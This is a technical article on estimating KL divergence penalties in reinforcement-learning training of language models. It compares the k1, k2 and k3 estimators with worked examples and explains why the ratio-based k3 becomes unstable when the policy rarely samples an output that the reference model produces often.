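# The instability of the ratio estimator of KL divergence on rare samples, and the squared log-ratio alternative in language-model training

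## How a KL penalty enters language-model training

Developers add a KL penalty to the reinforcement learning of a language model to keep the model from drifting far from an earlier version of itself. The penalty is based on Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Trainers cannot compute it exactly over all the texts a model could write, so they estimate it from the texts the model generates. Many use the ratio estimator, k3, which contains the probability of an output under the earlier model divided by its probability under the current one. This ratio has no upper limit, so when the current model gives a sampled output almost no probability, the estimate and its gradient can both become extremely large. The squared log-ratio, k2, grows much more slowly in the same situation, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue for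 using it instead in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*.

### Rewards and the policy gradient

A language model reads a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To write, a program draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole output y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its log-probability is a sum:

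log π_θ(y) = Σ_t log π_θ(token t, given the prompt and the tokens before t)

Here π_θ is the policy, which is the reinforcement-learning name for the model in training, and θ stands for its parameters.

Reinforcement learning raises the probability of outputs that earn a high reward R. The reward may come from a second model fitted to human preferences, or from a program that checks the output, for instance by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. The aim is to maximise the average reward over the policy's own outputs. Since ∇π_θ = π_θ ∇log π_θ, the gradient of that average is

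∇E[R] = Σ_y R(y) ∇π_θ(y) = E[R(y) ∇log π_θ(y)]

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π_θ(y) is the score function, which points in the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of y fastest. Trainers can estimate the policy gradient by sampling outputs, multiplying the score function of each by its reward, and averaging the results.

The score function has a mean of zero, because Σ_y π_θ(y) ∇log π_θ(y) = ∇Σ_y π_θ(y) = ∇1 = 0. Trainers can therefore subtract a baseline, such as the average reward for the prompt, from the reward without changing the expected gradient. The reward minus the baseline is the advantage, A.

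This procedure optimises only R, which causes trouble when R is an imperfect stand-in for what people want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI trained GPT-3 against a reward model to produce InstructGPT, and penalised drift at every token to limit over-optimisation, where a policy learns to score well without getting better. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) gives two more reasons for the penalty, which are to limit drift away from natural language and to limit the forgetting of earlier skills. Drift is measured from the reference model, π_ref, a frozen model that is usually the one from which reinforcement learning started.

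### KL divergence, in both directions

KL divergence averages the log of a ratio of probabilities. The result depends on which distribution does the averaging:

reverse KL = KL(π_θ, π_ref) = Σ_y π_θ(y) log(π_θ(y)/π_ref(y))

forward KL = KL(π_ref, π_θ) = Σ_y π_ref(y) log(π_ref(y)/π_θ(y))

Both are zero when the two models agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Take a vocabulary of three tokens and a single next-token choice:

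| Token | Policy π_θ | Reference π_ref | log(π_θ/π_ref) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.336 |
| B | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.034 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.20 | −2.996 |

With natural logarithms, the reverse KL is 0.2355 − 0.0098 − 0.0300, or about 0.196. The forward KL is −0.1682 + 0.0102 + 0.5991, or about 0.441. Its largest term, 0.5991, comes from token C, which is likely under the reference but has almost no probability under the policy.

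If C becomes ten times rarer under the policy, at 0.001, and B takes the spare probability, the reverse KL rises slightly to 0.229 while the forward KL doubles to 0.892. As C's probability approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL settles at 0.236 because the policy's own average gives C less and less weight. The reverse KL, which trainers normally want to penalise, therefore stays stable when the policy almost never produces a token. The problem with rare samples comes from estimating it.

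The usual training objective is the average reward minus β times the reverse KL:

maximise E[R(y)] − β KL(π_θ, π_ref)

The coefficient β controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference policy. This objective has a known best policy, which Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, describes as the reference tilted by the reward. It multiplies each π_ref(y) by exp(R(y)/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. If the reference gives token A a probability of 0.5, and A earns a reward of 1 while the other tokens earn 0, the best policy gives A a probability of 0.73 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.25.

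β need not stay fixed. Lambert notes that the first work to train language models this way picked a target KL and let a controller adjust β, raising it when the measured KL ran above the target and lowering it when the KL fell below, by at most 2% per step. Today a small constant is more common, where there is a penalty at all.

### Why trainers estimate

The sums above run over three tokens, but for a real model they run over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5120 outputs of length 1,024, which is too many to sum over.

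At each position in a sampled output, a trainer can compute the KL between the two next-token distributions exactly by summing over the vocabulary. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes this version alongside the sampled ones. Adding up these values along each output and averaging over the policy's outputs gives the reverse KL of whole sequences. However, this requires the full next-token distribution from both models at every position. For a batch of 1,024 outputs with 1,024 tokens each, storing these distributions would take about 10^11 numbers per model, or roughly 210 gigabytes at two bytes per number. The log-probabilities of the tokens the policy chose come to about a million numbers. Most trainers keep only those and discard the rest, as Lambert's example code does.

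From these numbers they build an estimator, a formula that turns samples into a guess at an unknown quantity. Two properties matter:

bias = E[estimate] − true value

variance = E[(estimate − E[estimate])²]

Averaging over N independent samples divides the variance by N and does nothing for the bias.

The simplest estimator of the reverse KL, called k1, is the log-ratio log(π_θ/π_ref) on a sampled output. In the three-token example, it returns 0.336, −0.034 or −2.996. Its average is exactly the reverse KL, 0.196, so it is unbiased. But its variance is 0.131, which means a standard deviation of about 0.36, almost twice the KL itself. Token C is drawn only 1% of the time but accounts for 78% of that variance. It is easy to see why people looked for a steadier estimator, and k3 is the one that became popular.

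### PPO, GRPO and old samples

Generating text is slow, so trainers often take several update steps on one batch. After the first step the samples no longer come from the current policy. They come from the old policy, π_old, and training has become off-policy. The importance weight ρ = π_θ/π_old corrects for this, because for any quantity f

E_old[ρ f] = Σ_y π_old(y) (π_θ(y)/π_old(y)) f(y) = E_θ[f]

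The correction removes the bias but increases variance. The weight cannot fall below zero but has no upper limit, so a few tokens that were unlikely under the old policy can dominate the gradient estimate (*Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, 2026).

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm behind InstructGPT, limits the effect of the weight ρ by clipping. For each token it maximises the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)A, where ε is a small number such as 0.2. With ε = 0.2, once a token with positive A is 20% more likely than it was under the old policy, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. PPO also trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward, and uses its prediction as the baseline.

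That network is typically about as large as the policy, and the DeepSeek team wanted to remove it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for each question (64 in the paper's runs) and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The advantage of output i is its reward minus that mean, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO keeps the clipping. It became widely known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and DeepSeek used it again to train the domain experts behind its V4 models.

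### Two places to put the penalty

PPO and GRPO also differ in where the KL penalty goes, and this matters more than it first appears to. In outline:

```
logp     = log_prob(policy, tokens)      # carries gradients
ref_logp = log_prob(reference, tokens)   # frozen

# In the reward (PPO, InstructGPT)
penalty      = detach(logp - ref_logp)   # k1, a fixed number per token
reward       = -beta * penalty
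reward[last] = reward[last] + R
A            = advantage(reward, value_model)
loss         = clipped_loss(logp, old_logp, A)

# As a loss (GRPO)
A       = (R - mean(group_R)) / std(group_R)
penalty = k3(logp, ref_logp)             # gradients flow through it
loss    = clipped_loss(logp, old_logp, A) + beta * mean(penalty)
```

A KL penalty can enter training through the reward or through the loss. The first version subtracts the penalty from the reward as a fixed number, without differentiating it. Each token gets a penalty for its own drift from the reference model, and the final token also gets the reward for the whole output. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes this setup and uses a penalty coefficient β of 0.05 in most of its runs. The second version adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it directly. *DeepSeekMath* does this to avoid complicating the advantage calculation,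 and sets β to 0.04.

The two versions do not produce the same gradient. For any estimate k that depends on the policy,

∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π_θ]

The first term, E[∇k], covers the change in the estimate on the outputs already sampled, and the second, E[k ∇log π_θ], covers the change in how often the policy produces those outputs. Shah and colleagues explain that the software that computes gradients cannot differentiate through the sampling step, so a penalty placed as a loss yields only the first term, while a penalty in the reward yields only the second. With k1 in the reward, omitting the first term does no harm because ∇k1 is the score function, whose mean is zero. With k3, neither placement alone gives the gradient of the reverse KL.

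Either way, each sampled token contributes its score function times a number, the gradient coefficient. A penalty can have a reasonable average value and still produce an extreme coefficient for one token.

### Who still uses a penalty

Many recent training recipes have no KL penalty. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the projects that dropped the KL loss, and Light-R1 and Logic-RL among those that kept it. Both groups reported good results. The Skywork team trained with and without the loss and reported in the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) that a k3 loss pulled the policy back towards the reference until progress on competition mathematics stalled. Their released models use β = 0. The reinforcement-learning objective of *Olmo 3* (2025) also has no KL term.

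Reasons for removing the KL penalty vary. Wolfe's *GRPO++* points out that a model learning to reason at length may have to move far from its starting point, so penalizing that movement makes less sense. *GLM-5* (2026) removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement". *Aryabhata 2* (2026) removed it because the policy and a reference model would not both fit in the memory of two H100 GPUs.

Lambert sees the penalty disappearing from recipes for agents that use tools, where drift from the model that generated the samples is the more pressing problem. To limit that drift, GLM-5's training discards any token whose probability differs by more than a factor of two between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. Lambert also lists the Kimi models from K2 to K3 as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. However, according to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*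 (2026), the objectives for Kimi K1.5 and K2 include a log-ratio against a recent copy of the policy, which is repeatedly replaced during training.

Other teams have kept the penalty, and some have evidence that they need it. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), the GRPO baseline collapsed without a penalty when rewards were sparse, and its error rose during training. However, that penalty ties the policy to the snapshot that generated the data. Liu and colleagues cite ProRL as a case where the penalty helps keep long runs stable. ProRL uses k2 as a loss and periodically resets the reference model. *ReviewGuard* (2026), an applied project that trains a model to assist with peer review, uses the older arrangement of a frozen reference model, with a penalty coefficient of 0.1.

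*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that a weak KL penalty, or none, can work better for mathematics, and that other domains benefit from different strengths. DeepSeek kept the KL term in GRPO but multiplied the k3 estimator by the importance weight. It made this change because, when the policy gives a sampled token far less probability than the reference does, the gradient of the original k3 puts an unbounded weight on making that token more likely.

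## The three estimators and the case for the ratio form

The names k1, k2 and k3 come from John Schulman's blog post *Approximating KL Divergence* (2020). Schulman wrote it to justify averaging half the squared difference between two log-probabilities instead of the plain difference used in the standard formula. The post covers probability distributions in general and assumes that one can compute the probability of any sample under both distributions but cannot sum over all possible samples. A trainer who has kept only the log-probabilities of the generated tokens cannot compute that sum either.

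With samples from the policy and r = π_ref/π_θ, the estimators are

k1 = −log r

k2 = ½ (log r)²

k3 = r − 1 − log r

For the three-token example, they give these values:

| Token | Policy π_θ | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.714 | 0.336 | 0.057 | 0.051 |
| B | 0.29 | 1.034 | −0.034 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.01 | 20 | −2.996 | 4.487 | 16.004 |
| Average over the policy's samples | | 1 | 0.196 | 0.085 | 0.196 |

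The true reverse KL is 0.196, so k1 and k3 are right on average and k2 is not.

### The log-ratio and its noise

k1 averages to the reverse KL by definition, but a single value is negative whenever the reference gives the sampled output more probability than the policy does. In the example this happens with tokens B and C, which make up 30% of draws. The average of a small batch can also come out negative, which is impossible for a real KL.

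Schulman attributes the high variance of k1 to the fact that about half the samples give a negative value, while the KL is always positive. Zhang (2025), in *Re-understanding KL Approximation from an RL-for-LLM Lens*, objects that a change of sign does not by itself create variance, and blames a few extreme log-ratios that dominate the average. Zhang is right about the signs, but k1 can be noisy without any extreme values. If two distributions are close, with log-ratios of typical size d, then k1 fluctuates by about d while the KL is only about d²/2. The noise relative to the KL is therefore about 2/d, which doubles when d halves.

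Another complaint about negative values comes from *MDPO* (2025), which trains diffusion language models (models that write by filling in masked tokens over several passes). It warns that subtracting a negative penalty may reward the model for "negative divergences". This worry seems overstated for k1 in the reward. k1 is negative on tokens that the policy makes less likely than the reference does, and a bonus on those tokens pushes their probability back up, as a KL penalty should. Negative values are more of a nuisance on a monitoring chart, or for a controller that adjusts β from the measured KL.

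### Why the squared log-ratio is nearly right

k2 avoids negative values by squaring. It looks like an arbitrary thing to do, and Schulman's explanation of why it works rests on the average of r:

E_θ[r] = Σ_y π_θ(y) (π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)) = Σ_y π_ref(y) = 1

So r − 1 has a mean of zero over the policy's samples. Now take any smooth function f with f(1) = 0 and expand it around r = 1:

f(r) ≈ f′(1)(r − 1) + ½ f″(1)(r − 1)²

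Averaging removes the first term and leaves

E_θ[f(r)] ≈ ½ f″(1) E_θ[(r − 1)²]

The average on the right is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how widely the ratio varies. The second derivative of f(r) = −log r, whose average is the reverse KL, is 1/r², and the second derivative of f(r) = ½(log r)² is (1 − log r)/r². Both equal 1 at r = 1, so both averages are close to half the chi-squared divergence when the two distributions are close. They first differ in the third-order terms.

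Schulman states this as a property of f-divergences, the family of measures E_θ[f(r)] with a convex f. Every smooth member of the family matches KL to second order, up to a constant factor. The average of k2 is not strictly a member, because ½(log r)² stops being convex once r passes e, about 2.72. The argument still holds, since the expansion uses only the behaviour of f near r = 1, but it doesn't cover larger ratios.

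An exact expression for the average appears in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*:

E_θ[k2] = ½ Var_θ(log r) + ½ (reverse KL)²

k2 can be biased in either direction. In the three-token example, it averages 0.085, which is 57% too low. In the second of Schulman's tests, described below, it is 25% too high.

### Building k3 from a control variate

Schulman then asks for an estimator that keeps k2's low variance without its bias. The standard tool is a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that moves against the noisy estimate and cancels part of its fluctuation. Since r − 1 has a mean of zero, adding any multiple of it to k1 leaves the average unchanged:

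k_λ = −log r + λ(r − 1)

This is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL for every fixed λ, provided the policy can produce everything the reference can. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that a finite reverse KL requires the converse, that the reference can produce everything the policy can. If the policy gives zero probability to outputs that hold 5% of the reference's probability, then r averages 0.95 and k3 averages 0.05 less than the KL.

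Amini and colleagues also prove that the control variate moves in the right direction. Its covariance with k1 follows in two lines:

Cov(k1, r − 1) = E_θ[−r log r] − E_θ[−log r]

= −(forward KL) − (reverse KL)

The second line uses the fact that multiplying by r turns an average over the policy's samples into an average over the reference's. The covariance is never positive, so a small positive λ lowers the variance whenever the two models differ and the variance of r is finite. In full,

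Var(k_λ) = Var(k1) + λ² Var(r) − 2λ (forward KL + reverse KL)

and the variance is lowest at

λ* = (forward KL + reverse KL) / Var(r)

Computing λ* requires the divergences that the trainer is trying to estimate. Amini and colleagues suggest estimating λ* from a pilot sample. Schulman instead sets λ = 1 because this guarantees that the estimate is never negative.

To show that k3 is never negative, let g(r) = r − 1 − log r. Its derivative, 1 − 1/r, is negative for r below 1 and positive for r above 1, so g has its minimum at r = 1, where g(1) = 0. Geometrically, k3 is the vertical gap between the line r − 1 and the curve log r. The curve never rises above the line because the logarithm is concave and the line is tangent to it at r = 1. No other λ guarantees a nonnegative estimate, because k_λ has slope λ − 1 at r = 1, so it crosses zero there and is negative on one side unless λ = 1.

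Choosing λ = 1 therefore guarantees a non-negative estimate, but as Amini and colleagues note, its variance may be higher than that of plain k1.

Schulman extends the construction to other divergences. For any convex f with f(1) = 0, the gap between f and its tangent line at r = 1, f(r) − f′(1)(r − 1), is a non-negative estimate of the matching f-divergence. With f(r) = r log r, this gives r log r − (r − 1), which estimates the forward KL from the policy's own samples.

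A series expansion shows how k2 and k3 are related. Since r = exp(log r),

k3 = ½(log r)² + (log r)³/6 + (log r)⁴/24 + …

The first term is k2, so the two estimators are almost the same when r is near 1. At r = 1.1, k2 is 0.0045 and k3 is 0.0047. At r = 20, the value for token C, k2 is 4.5 and k3 is 16.0.

### Schulman's two tests

Schulman compared the estimators on two pairs of normal distributions, all with a standard deviation of 1, using ten million samples for each pair. The means were 0.1 apart in the first pair and 1 apart in the second.

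| True KL | Measure | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | Bias / true KL | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.005 | Standard deviation / true KL | 20 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | Bias / true KL | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | Standard deviation / true KL | 2 | 1.73 | 1.7 |

In the first test, k1 performs far worse than k2 and k3. To bring the standard error down to 10% of the true KL, a trainer would need 40,000 independent samples with k1 and about 200 with k2 or k3. k2's bias is only 0.2%, so it performs about as well as k3. In the second test, k2 overestimates the KL by a quarter, while k3 is unbiased and slightly less variable. Schulman concludes that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator".

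That verdict fits the two tests, but they cover a narrow range of cases. k3 needs 1/200 as many samples as k1 in the first test, but only about 28% fewer in the second. This is because the best weight, λ*, falls from 0.995 for the first pair, where k3's λ = 1 is almost ideal, to 0.58 for the second. Using 0.58 there would cut the standard deviation from 1.7 times the true KL to 1.29 times. If the means move a little further apart, to a true KL of about 0.63, k3's variance is as high as k1's.

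Both pairs also have equal widths, which limits how extreme the ratio gets. When the means are μ apart, log r is μx − μ²/2, which is linear in the sample x. If the reference is wider than the policy, log r grows with the square of x far from the centre, and the variance of k3 can be infinite.

A later comparison supports Schulman's ranking under similar conditions. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, used a policy that chooses among 100 options. They drew the reference's logits (the scores that a softmax turns into probabilities) from a standard normal distribution, then added a second standard normal draw to each to get the policy's logits. They averaged each estimator over n samples, repeated the experiment 100 times and measured the mean squared error, which combines both kinds of inaccuracy:

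mean squared error = bias² + variance/n

With few samples, k2 and k3 both had lower error than k1. With many samples, k2's bias stopped its error from falling further, and k1 became more accurate than k2. k3 did better than k1 overall.

In Schulman's second test, k1 has a variance of 1, while k2 has a variance of 0.75 and a bias of 0.125, so k1 becomes more accurate than k2 beyond 16 samples. A training batch can contain a million tokens, so for measuring the KL, k2's bias soon matters more than its lower variance. The experiment that adds standard normal noise to the logits does not test k3 under harder conditions than Schulman's second test, because the log-ratios have roughly the same spread and the true KL is again near 0.5.

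### From a blog post to GRPO

The DeepSeek team took GRPO's k3 formula from Schulman's post and applied it to each token, citing Schulman's findings that it is unbiased and never negative. This is sound for measuring KL. Each token's k3 is an unbiased estimate of the KL between the two next-token distributions at that position, so the sum along an output is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL for whole sequences.

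The formula spread with the algorithm. The GRPO trainer in TRL, an open-source library for training language models, uses Schulman's approximator, according to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*. Tang and Munos remark that k3 became popular without being formally published. By late 2025, k1 and k3 were the most common choices in practice, which Shah and colleagues gave as a reason for leaving k2 out of their study.

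Schulman measured how accurately each formula estimates the KL, and mentions that in reinforcement learning the number is often just a diagnostic. But GRPO differentiates k3, and a formula that estimates the KL accurately may not give an accurate gradient.

The proof that r − 1 has a mean of zero also requires samples from the current policy. With samples from the old policy, the average of r is

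E_old[r] = Σ_y π_old(y) π_ref(y)/π_θ(y)

which need not equal 1. Multiplying by the importance weight ρ = π_θ/π_old, as DeepSeek later did, cancels π_θ and restores the average of 1.

### When the ratio is upside down

Some papers mistakenly print k3 with the policy in the numerator of the ratio. The mistake is easy to make because Schulman defines r as p/q, where q is the sampling distribution, so a reader who takes p to mean "policy" will invert the ratio. Tang and Munos give the correct k3 formula but once describe the control variate in terms of π_θ/π_ref.

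Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, a paper on training with little data, invert the ratio everywhere it occurs. In terms of r, their k3 is

1/r − 1 + log r

This is still never negative, because it is the same function g applied to 1/r. But it is not an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL under the policy's samples. The term that should average to zero now has the mean

E_θ[1/r − 1] = Σ_y π_θ(y)²/π_ref(y) − 1

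which is positive unless the two models are identical. In the three-token example it is 0.261. The log term contributes −0.196, because its sign has flipped, and the total is 0.065, a third of the true KL. The formula would be correct for samples from the reference model, where it estimates the forward KL. The same inversion makes their printed k1 average to minus the reverse KL. Subtracted from a reward as written, it would pay the policy to drift. SeRL's own training uses k1, so the error in the k3 formula should not affect its results.

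Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, introduce a training method called ESPO. They give k3 correctly in the main text, but in an appendix they invert the ratio and leave the logarithm alone:

1/r − 1 − log r

This version loses both of k3's advantages. It is negative whenever r is above 1, and its average is too high.

| Version | Formula | Value for token C | Average over the policy's samples |
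|---|---|---|---|
| Correct k3 | r − 1 − log r | 16.00 | 0.196 |
| Fang and colleagues | 1/r − 1 + log r | 2.05 | 0.065 |
| Ou and colleagues, appendix | 1/r − 1 − log r | −3.95 | 0.457 |

The inversion also changes which samples produce very large values. The correct k3 becomes very large when the policy gives a sampled output far less probability than the reference does, whereas both inverted versions do so when the policy gives it far more. This affects how to read Ou and colleagues' analysis of k3's instability in their own training runs, which appears in the same appendix as the inverted formula. A quick way to check any implementation is to confirm that the model that generated the samples is in the denominator.

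## Why the estimate fails on rare samples

k3 is unbiased because r averages exactly 1 over the policy's samples. If the policy has almost stopped producing an output that the reference still produces often, much of that average comes from samples that almost never turn up. Until one does, k3 is too low, and when one does, k3 is far too high. This happens even when a trainer uses k3 only to measure drift and never differentiates it.

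### A token drawn once in a million

Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.999999 and 0.000001, and the reference gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The true reverse KL is about 0.105.

| | r | k1 | k2 | k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common token | 0.9 | 0.1054 | 0.0056 | 0.0054 |
| Rare token | 100,000 | −11.5 | 66.3 | 99,987 |
| Average over the policy's samples | 1 | 0.1053 | 0.0056 | 0.1053 |
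| Standard deviation | 100 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 100 |

k3 has the right average, but the rare token supplies 95% of it. A trainer who averages k3 over 1,000 samples will miss that token 99.9% of the time and get 0.0054, which is about 20 times too low. About once in a thousand runs the token turns up, and the average jumps to roughly 100, or 950 times too high. No batch of 1,000 samples can give an answer anywhere near 0.105.

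k1 does best here. It gives 0.105 on a batch without the rare token and 0.094 on a batch that contains it once. To bring the standard error down to 10% of the true KL, a trainer needs two independent samples with k1 and about 90 million with k3.

k2 has no such spikes, but it is badly biased. Its average is 0.0056 however many samples the trainer takes. The policy almost always picks the same token, so log r hardly varies, and the average comes to little more than half the square of the true KL.

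k3 fails on rare samples because of its control variate, r − 1. On the common token, r − 1 is −0.1, so k3 is lower than k1 by nearly the whole KL. The rare token makes up the difference by adding 99,999 about once in a million draws. In this example, the variance is smallest when r − 1 has a weight λ of about 0.00012, but k3 uses a weight of 1.

Checking the spread of the samples does not help. In 999 runs out of 1,000, all the samples are the common token, so the k3 values are identical and their standard deviation is zero. A trainer who computed an error bar from them would conclude that 0.0054 was exact. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, study the general case of averages that depend on a ratio of two probability distributions, and call the variance computed from the samples an unreliable test of whether such an average has converged.

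The problem gets worse as the token gets rarer. In the next table the reference still gives the second token a probability of 0.1, and only the policy changes:

| Policy's probability of the rare token | True KL | Std. dev. of k1 | Std. dev. of k2 | Std. dev. of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.071 | 0.239 | 0.263 | 0.67 |
| 0.0001 | 0.105 | 0.070 | 0.239 | 9.9 |
| 0.000001 | 0.105 | 0.012 | 0.066 | 100 |
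| 0.00000001 | 0.105 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 1,000 |

The true KL barely changes after the second row. k1 and k2 become less noisy because their extreme values on the rare token grow slowly, while the token becomes much less frequent. k3 becomes ten times noisier each time the token becomes a hundred times rarer.

To see why, let p be the policy's probability of a token and q the reference's, and let p shrink towards zero. The token's share of each average is its value times p:

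share of the average of k1 = p log(p/q) → 0

share of the average of k3 = q − p + p log(p/q) → q

share of the average of k3² ≈ p (q/p)² = q²/p → ∞

As a token's probability under the policy approaches zero, its contribution to the average of k1 also approaches zero, as does its contribution to the true KL. Its contribution to the average of k3 approaches q, the token's probability under the reference model, and its contribution to the mean square of k3 grows without limit.

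### How chi-squared divergence sets the noise

The sum of q²/p over all tokens, minus 1, is the chi-squared divergence. It is also the variance of r. Setting λ = 1 in the variance formula from the previous section gives

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + χ² − 2 (forward KL + reverse KL)

k3 is therefore noisier than k1 whenever the chi-squared divergence exceeds twice the sum of the two KL divergences. In the two-token example, the chi-squared divergence is about 10,000 and twice the sum is 2.3. The condition also holds in the much milder three-token example. There the two sides are 3.67 and 1.27, and k3 has a standard deviation of 1.59 against 0.36 for k1. Shah and colleagues repeat the common view that k3 has lower variance than k1, but this is true only when the condition fails.

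Chi-squared divergence is so much more sensitive than KL because it averages the square of the ratio, while KL averages its logarithm. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), a paper on simulating rare events, explains that rare, very large ratios dominate the first average and that the logarithm dampens them in the second. It also gives an inequality between the two, which in this setting is

χ² ≥ exp(forward KL) − 1

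There is no matching upper limit, so the chi-squared divergence can be enormous, or infinite, when the KL is modest.

How many samples does it take for the average of r to settle near 1? *Importance Sampling* (2015) finds that the number grows in proportion to the chi-squared divergence. Chatterjee and Diaconis think this is often far too pessimistic. They show that roughly exp(forward KL) samples are enough, and also necessary, provided that log r stays close to its mean over the reference's samples. For the lower limit, they take n = exp(forward KL − t) samples and prove that, for any t ≥ 0 and any δ between 0 and 1,

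P(average of r ≥ 1 − δ) ≤ e^(−t/2) + P_ref(log r ≤ forward KL − t/2) / (1 − δ)

The second probability on the right is taken over the reference's samples. When it is small, a batch with far fewer samples than the threshold will usually have an average ratio well below 1. For example, if the forward KL between whole outputs is 20, the threshold is around 500 million samples. With a thousand samples, the average ratio would usually be close to zero, so the average of k3 would be almost 1 lower than the average of k1.

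The k3 estimate can't be more than 1 lower than the average of −log r, because r is never negative. An error of that size matters little when the KL is 20 but is serious when the KL is small. In the two-token example, exp(forward KL) is only 2.9, and three samples do usually give an average ratio of 0.9, a decent estimate of 1. However, the missing 0.1 is about as large as the KL itself. For k3, the error in the average ratio has to be small compared with the KL, and the more optimistic sample count, exp(forward KL), doesn't guarantee that.

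### Two normal distributions of equal width

The same formulas explain why Schulman found k3 so good in the tests on normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. With the policy centred at zero and the reference at μ, log r is itself normal, with mean −μ²/2 and variance μ². The reverse and forward KL are both μ²/2, and the average of r² is exp(μ²), so the chi-squared divergence is exp(μ²) − 1. The variances are

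Var(k1) = μ²

Var(k2) = μ⁴/2 + μ⁶/4

Var(k3) = exp(μ²) − 1 − μ²

| μ | True KL | Average of k2 | Std. dev. of k1 | Std. dev. of k2 | Std. dev. of k3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 4.9 | 7.0 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 14.6 | 3 | 14.9 | 90 |

Dividing the standard deviations in the first two rows by the true KL reproduces Schulman's figures. For small μ, the variance of k3 is close to μ⁴/2, far below k1's variance of μ². But k3's variance grows exponentially in μ², so k3 eventually becomes the noisier estimator. This happens at a KL of about 0.63, where exp(μ²) overtakes 1 + 2μ². k3 becomes noisier than k2 at about 0.73. Schulman's larger test used a KL of 0.5, slightly below both crossovers.

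At μ = 3 the ranking is completely reversed. Reaching a standard error of 10% of the true KL takes about 45 samples with k1 and 40,000 with k3. Half of the reference's probability now lies beyond x = 3, but only about one in 740 samples from the policy falls there, so the average of r depends heavily on those few samples. k2 doesn't measure the KL any better, because its average is more than three times the true value. In the two-token example its average was 19 times too low, so no fixed correction factor would correct both errors.

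### When the policy is narrower than the reference

Liu and colleagues give the exact point at which a policy becomes too narrow, compared with the reference, for k3 to have a finite variance. Let σ_θ and σ_ref be the standard deviations of two normal distributions. Far from the centre, the quantity to sum in the average of r² behaves like

π_ref(x)² / π_θ(x) ∝ exp(−x²/σ_ref² + x²/(2σ_θ²))

This shrinks only if the first term in the exponent outweighs the second. The variance of k3 is therefore finite only if

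σ_θ² > σ_ref² / 2

The policy must be at least about 71% as wide as the reference. In several dimensions, the corresponding condition is that 2Σ_θ − Σ_ref is positive definite, where Σ_θ and Σ_ref are the covariance matrices of the policy and the reference.

Liu and colleagues tested a case that breaks the condition by a wide margin. The reference had mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the policy had mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2, which gives a true KL of 1.134. They ran the comparison four times, with 10,000 samples each time. The table lists the runs in order of the standard deviation of k3 and adds the average ratio, which is the average of k3 minus the average of k1, plus 1.

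| Average of k1 | Average of k2 | Average of k3 | Std. dev. of k3 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.135 | 0.869 | 0.660 | 1.5 | 0.52 |
| 1.134 | 0.861 | 0.682 | 4.1 | 0.55 |
| 1.127 | 0.874 | 0.814 | 8.8 | 0.69 |
| 1.126 | 0.876 | 0.977 | 26.7 | 0.85 |

k1 was within 1% of the truth every time, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. k2 was steady but about 23% too low, which is its true bias here. k3 was too low in all four runs, by between 14% and 42%. Its estimate was worst in the run where its standard deviation was smallest. That run happened to contain the fewest extreme samples, so it looked the most trustworthy and was the furthest from the truth.

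Liu and colleagues attribute the low averages to sampling error, and the average ratios support this explanation. Hardly any of the policy's 10,000 draws fall outside the range from −0.7 to 0.9, which extends four standard deviations on either side of its mean. The reference has only 57% of its probability inside that range, so a typical run should give an average ratio of about 0.57. Drawing more samples would not help much, because about 95% of the reference's probability lies between −2 and 2, and the policy reaches those limits less than once in 10^20 draws.

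Their other counterexample produces a true bias. The policy is uniform between 0 and 1, and the reference is uniform between 0 and 2. The policy can never produce the upper half of the reference's range. Every sample has r = 0.5, so every sample gives

k1 = log 2 ≈ 0.693

k3 = 0.5 − 1 + log 2 ≈ 0.193

The true KL is 0.693, so k1 is exact and k3 is 0.5 too low, with any number of samples.

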